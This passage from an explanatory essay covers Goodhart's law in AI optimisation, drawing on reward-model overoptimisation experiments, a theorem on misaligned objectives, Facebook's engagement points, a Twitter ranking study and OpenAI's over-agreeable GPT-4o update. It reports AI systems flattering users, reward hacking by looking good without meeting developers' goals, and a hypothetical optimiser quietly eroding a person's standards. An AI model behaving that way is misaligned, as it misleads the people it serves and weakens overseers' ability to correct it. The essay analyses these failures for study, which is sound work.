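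The assumption that errors are independent of the true value is also doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are more likely at some levels than at others. Pushing the measure higher can then make the goal worse without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives another example, in which the goal is at its lowest when the measure is at its highest. Similarly, if people with the most pointless jobs had the strongest reasons to exaggerate how meaningful their work is, the highest scores could come from those jobs.

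### A score that helps and then harms

Gao and colleagues tested what happens when a program optimises an imperfect score. They also needed the true score, but asking people for it would have been expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then used the smaller models' scores to improve a chatbot's answers.

As the optimisation continued, the true score rose and then fell. Independent normal errors alone would only have slowed the rise, so at least one other mechanism must have contributed to the fall.

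One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that the improvement in the true score closely followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the chatbot would normally produce. It is the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The numbers *α* and *β* depend on the reward model.

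Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25. Keeping the best of 10 answers improves the true score by 0.83, and keeping the best of about 150 improves it by 1, the maximum. Keeping the best of 60,000, the largest number Gao and colleagues tried, improves it by only 0.66. In this example, fairly light selection achieves most of the possible improvement, and much heavier selection loses some of it.

### What the score leaves out

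A machine can also do harm by optimising a sign that contains no error, if the sign leaves out something important. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about this. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them. The main assumptions are as follows:

- The person always prefers more of each attribute.
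- Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute indefinitely means reducing another indefinitely.
- The objective never changes, and the machine pushes it as high as it can.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad.

Under these conditions, the machine will eventually lower the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

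To illustrate the problem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement ("meaningful interactions"), the diversity of the posts and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of their values can't add up to more than 100.

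Suppose the four attributes start at 2, 2, 6 and 7, for a total of 17, and none can fall below 0. The designers can measure only revenue and engagement quality, so they tell the machine to maximise the sum of those two. At first this raises the total, which reaches its maximum of 20 if both rise to 5 while diversity and well-being fall to 5. But the machine continues until revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start, even though meaningful interactions have increased as the designers asked.

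The assumption about limited resources may not hold for everything Ana cares about. For example, meaningful work might make her better company at home. But her time and energy are limited, so a machine that maximised her time with patients could leave her with no time to sleep.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent evaluated on only some qualities will put too little into the others. This conclusion is milder, and familiar to people who have worked towards performance targets.

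### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

Few companies have tried to optimise something like meaning as openly and on as large a scale as Facebook. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions". He said research had found that connecting with people we care about can be good for our well-being, whereas passively reading articles or watching videos may not be. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

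Facebook couldn't observe whether an interaction was meaningful, so it used a points system. Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents describing the system, and The Wall Street Journal reported on them in 2021. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth five, and a substantial comment or reshare was worth 30. The company adjusted the points according to how the people involved were connected.

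Before those adjustments, a post with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while one that drew long, furious comments from ten people would earn 300. People write long comments about things that matter to them, but also when they are angry with strangers.

Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. They also reported that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. The researchers proposed giving less weight to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for posts about civic matters and health, but according to the documents, Zuckerberg didn't want to extend it if that would significantly reduce the company's measure of meaningful social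 interactions.

Facebook replied that a change in ranking was not the source of the world's divisions, and that research had found partisan divisions growing long before the company existed. One of its engineering executives said people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team working on the problem. The company's response is reasonable if the charge is that Facebook caused political division in general, but it doesn't answer the narrower criticism that the points were a poor measure of meaningful interaction. The documents are weaker evidence than a published experiment, though, because a critic of the company chose which ones to leak.

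### What Twitter users said they wanted

A study of Twitter gives better evidence about the difference between what people respond to and what they want, although Twitter wasn't trying to optimise meaning. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether the person would reply, retweet, linger or engage in other ways. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

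Tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed more anger than the most recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and they made users feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that its algorithm made people spend more time on the site, which someone could easily have taken as evidence that they liked the algorithm.

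Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the collected tweets by how much each person said they wanted to see similar ones. The resulting timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but they may have contained more tweets that the person already agreed with.

Asking people directly therefore seems better than watching what they click on, at least until someone optimises for their answers. The users were rating tweets by people who were still writing for the old algorithm. If Twitter had adopted the new ranking, those writers would have had a reason to learn what makes people say they want more of something.

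### An over-agreeable chatbot

OpenAI had a similar problem with direct approval in April 2025. It released an update that caused GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, to flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said afterwards that it had added a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It believed that this signal and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before launch and decided to release the update. It later said that it would treat such behaviour problems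 as reasons to block a release.

This explanation comes from the company, which didn't publish an experiment that separated the thumbs-up signal from the other changes. But the explanation is plausible. If Ana asks a chatbot whether her work matters, she may well give a thumbs up to an answer that says it matters enormously, and her work may even feel more meaningful to her for an hour or two. A chatbot trained on many such ratings would learn to tell everyone that their work matters enormously, including people who would do better to change jobs.

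*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of similar failures, describes a general pattern in which answers with higher scores really are better early in training. Later, the model starts to produce unfamiliar kinds of answers, whose scores depend more on superficial features, and it learns to look good without meeting the developers' actual goal. It rarely fails completely, which makes the problem harder to notice.

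### Pushing less hard

Not every score goes wrong in this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment, and recommends testing a measure under the optimisation pressure it will face. If Ana's employer tries two rotas for a month each, asks her how worthwhile each month felt and keeps the one she rated higher, he puts very little pressure on her answers. He is choosing between only two rotas, and he designed neither to get a high rating.

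Gao and colleagues' experiment is good evidence for this kind of weak optimisation, since the true score improved before it fell. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) adds theoretical support. It proves, within its model, that an objective with only a little information about what people want can improve on the present if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' law. In the same model, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising an imperfect objective, unless the objective contains an astronomical amount of this information.

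It is hard to know when to stop. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a true score to compare with. Nobody has a true score for how meaningful Ana's year felt, so her employer would have to guess where the peak is, and he should probably stop well before it.

### Using several signs

Combining several signs helps if their errors are independent. Suppose each sign's error has the same variance as true meaning. If the employer averages four signs, the error's variance falls to a quarter, and the expected meaning at a score of 4 rises from 2 to 3.2.

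The practical evidence for combining signals is less encouraging. Facebook counted likes, comments, reshares and other signals, but a provocative post could raise all of them. Adding a signal seems to have made GPT-4o worse, because it weakened the influence of one that had been working. Ana's employer might do better to require every sign to reach a minimum level than to average them, so that a glowing diary couldn't make up for a friend's report that she was miserable. Even then, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem would apply to anything that none of the signs covered.

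### Checking again and changing the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that optimisation causes harm assumes that the objective never changes. They also prove that a machine can keep improving things if people regularly update its objective to cover the attributes that currently matter most. In the example of recommended posts, revenue and engagement quality start at only 2, so it makes sense to raise them first. Once they have caught up with diversity, the designers should change the objective or stop the machine.

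This guarantee requires that the machine not waste resources, change the world too quickly for people to react, or interfere with their ability to change its objective. Someone also has to know which attributes matter most at each check.

Companies have had some success with re-checking. Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. The Washington Post later reported from the leaked documents that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence afterwards, and used the site as much as before. OpenAI withdrew its update within days of complaints. But both companies acted after the harm had begun, and both were correcting problems that people could see. If a machine gradually lowered Ana's idea of what counts as meaningful, she might report at every check that nothing was wrong.

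It would help to keep one sign out of the objective, such as an occasional long conversation with someone who has no stake in the result. But if the designers keep changing the machine until this sign also looks good, they will be optimising it too, though more slowly.

### Limits on the score and on the methods

A designer can also limit what the machine gains from an extreme score. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward prevents the kind of failure that heavy-tailed errors cause. If the employer treats every score above 8 as equal to 8, the machine gains nothing more by reaching 100. It still gains by reaching 8, and the easiest way to do that may be flattery.

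AI developers often use a different limit, penalising a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had about the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, though they warn that the result may depend on the settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty works when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get a very high average score while hardly changing its behaviour, because a few answers with very large errors are enough to raise the average.

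The limit could instead apply to side effects. If a machine leaves every attribute outside its objective unchanged, any gain in the objective is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining this limit with regular updates eventually leads to the best possible outcome. They admit that it is hard to make a machine leave a large and unknown set of things alone. For Ana, that set would have to include her standards for what is meaningful.

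A penalty for unusual behaviour would probably rule out molecular smiley faces and surgery to make people smile, since ordinary managers and chatbots do neither. It would be much less effective at stopping an optimiser from telling Ana that her work matters more than it does, because people say that to each other every day.
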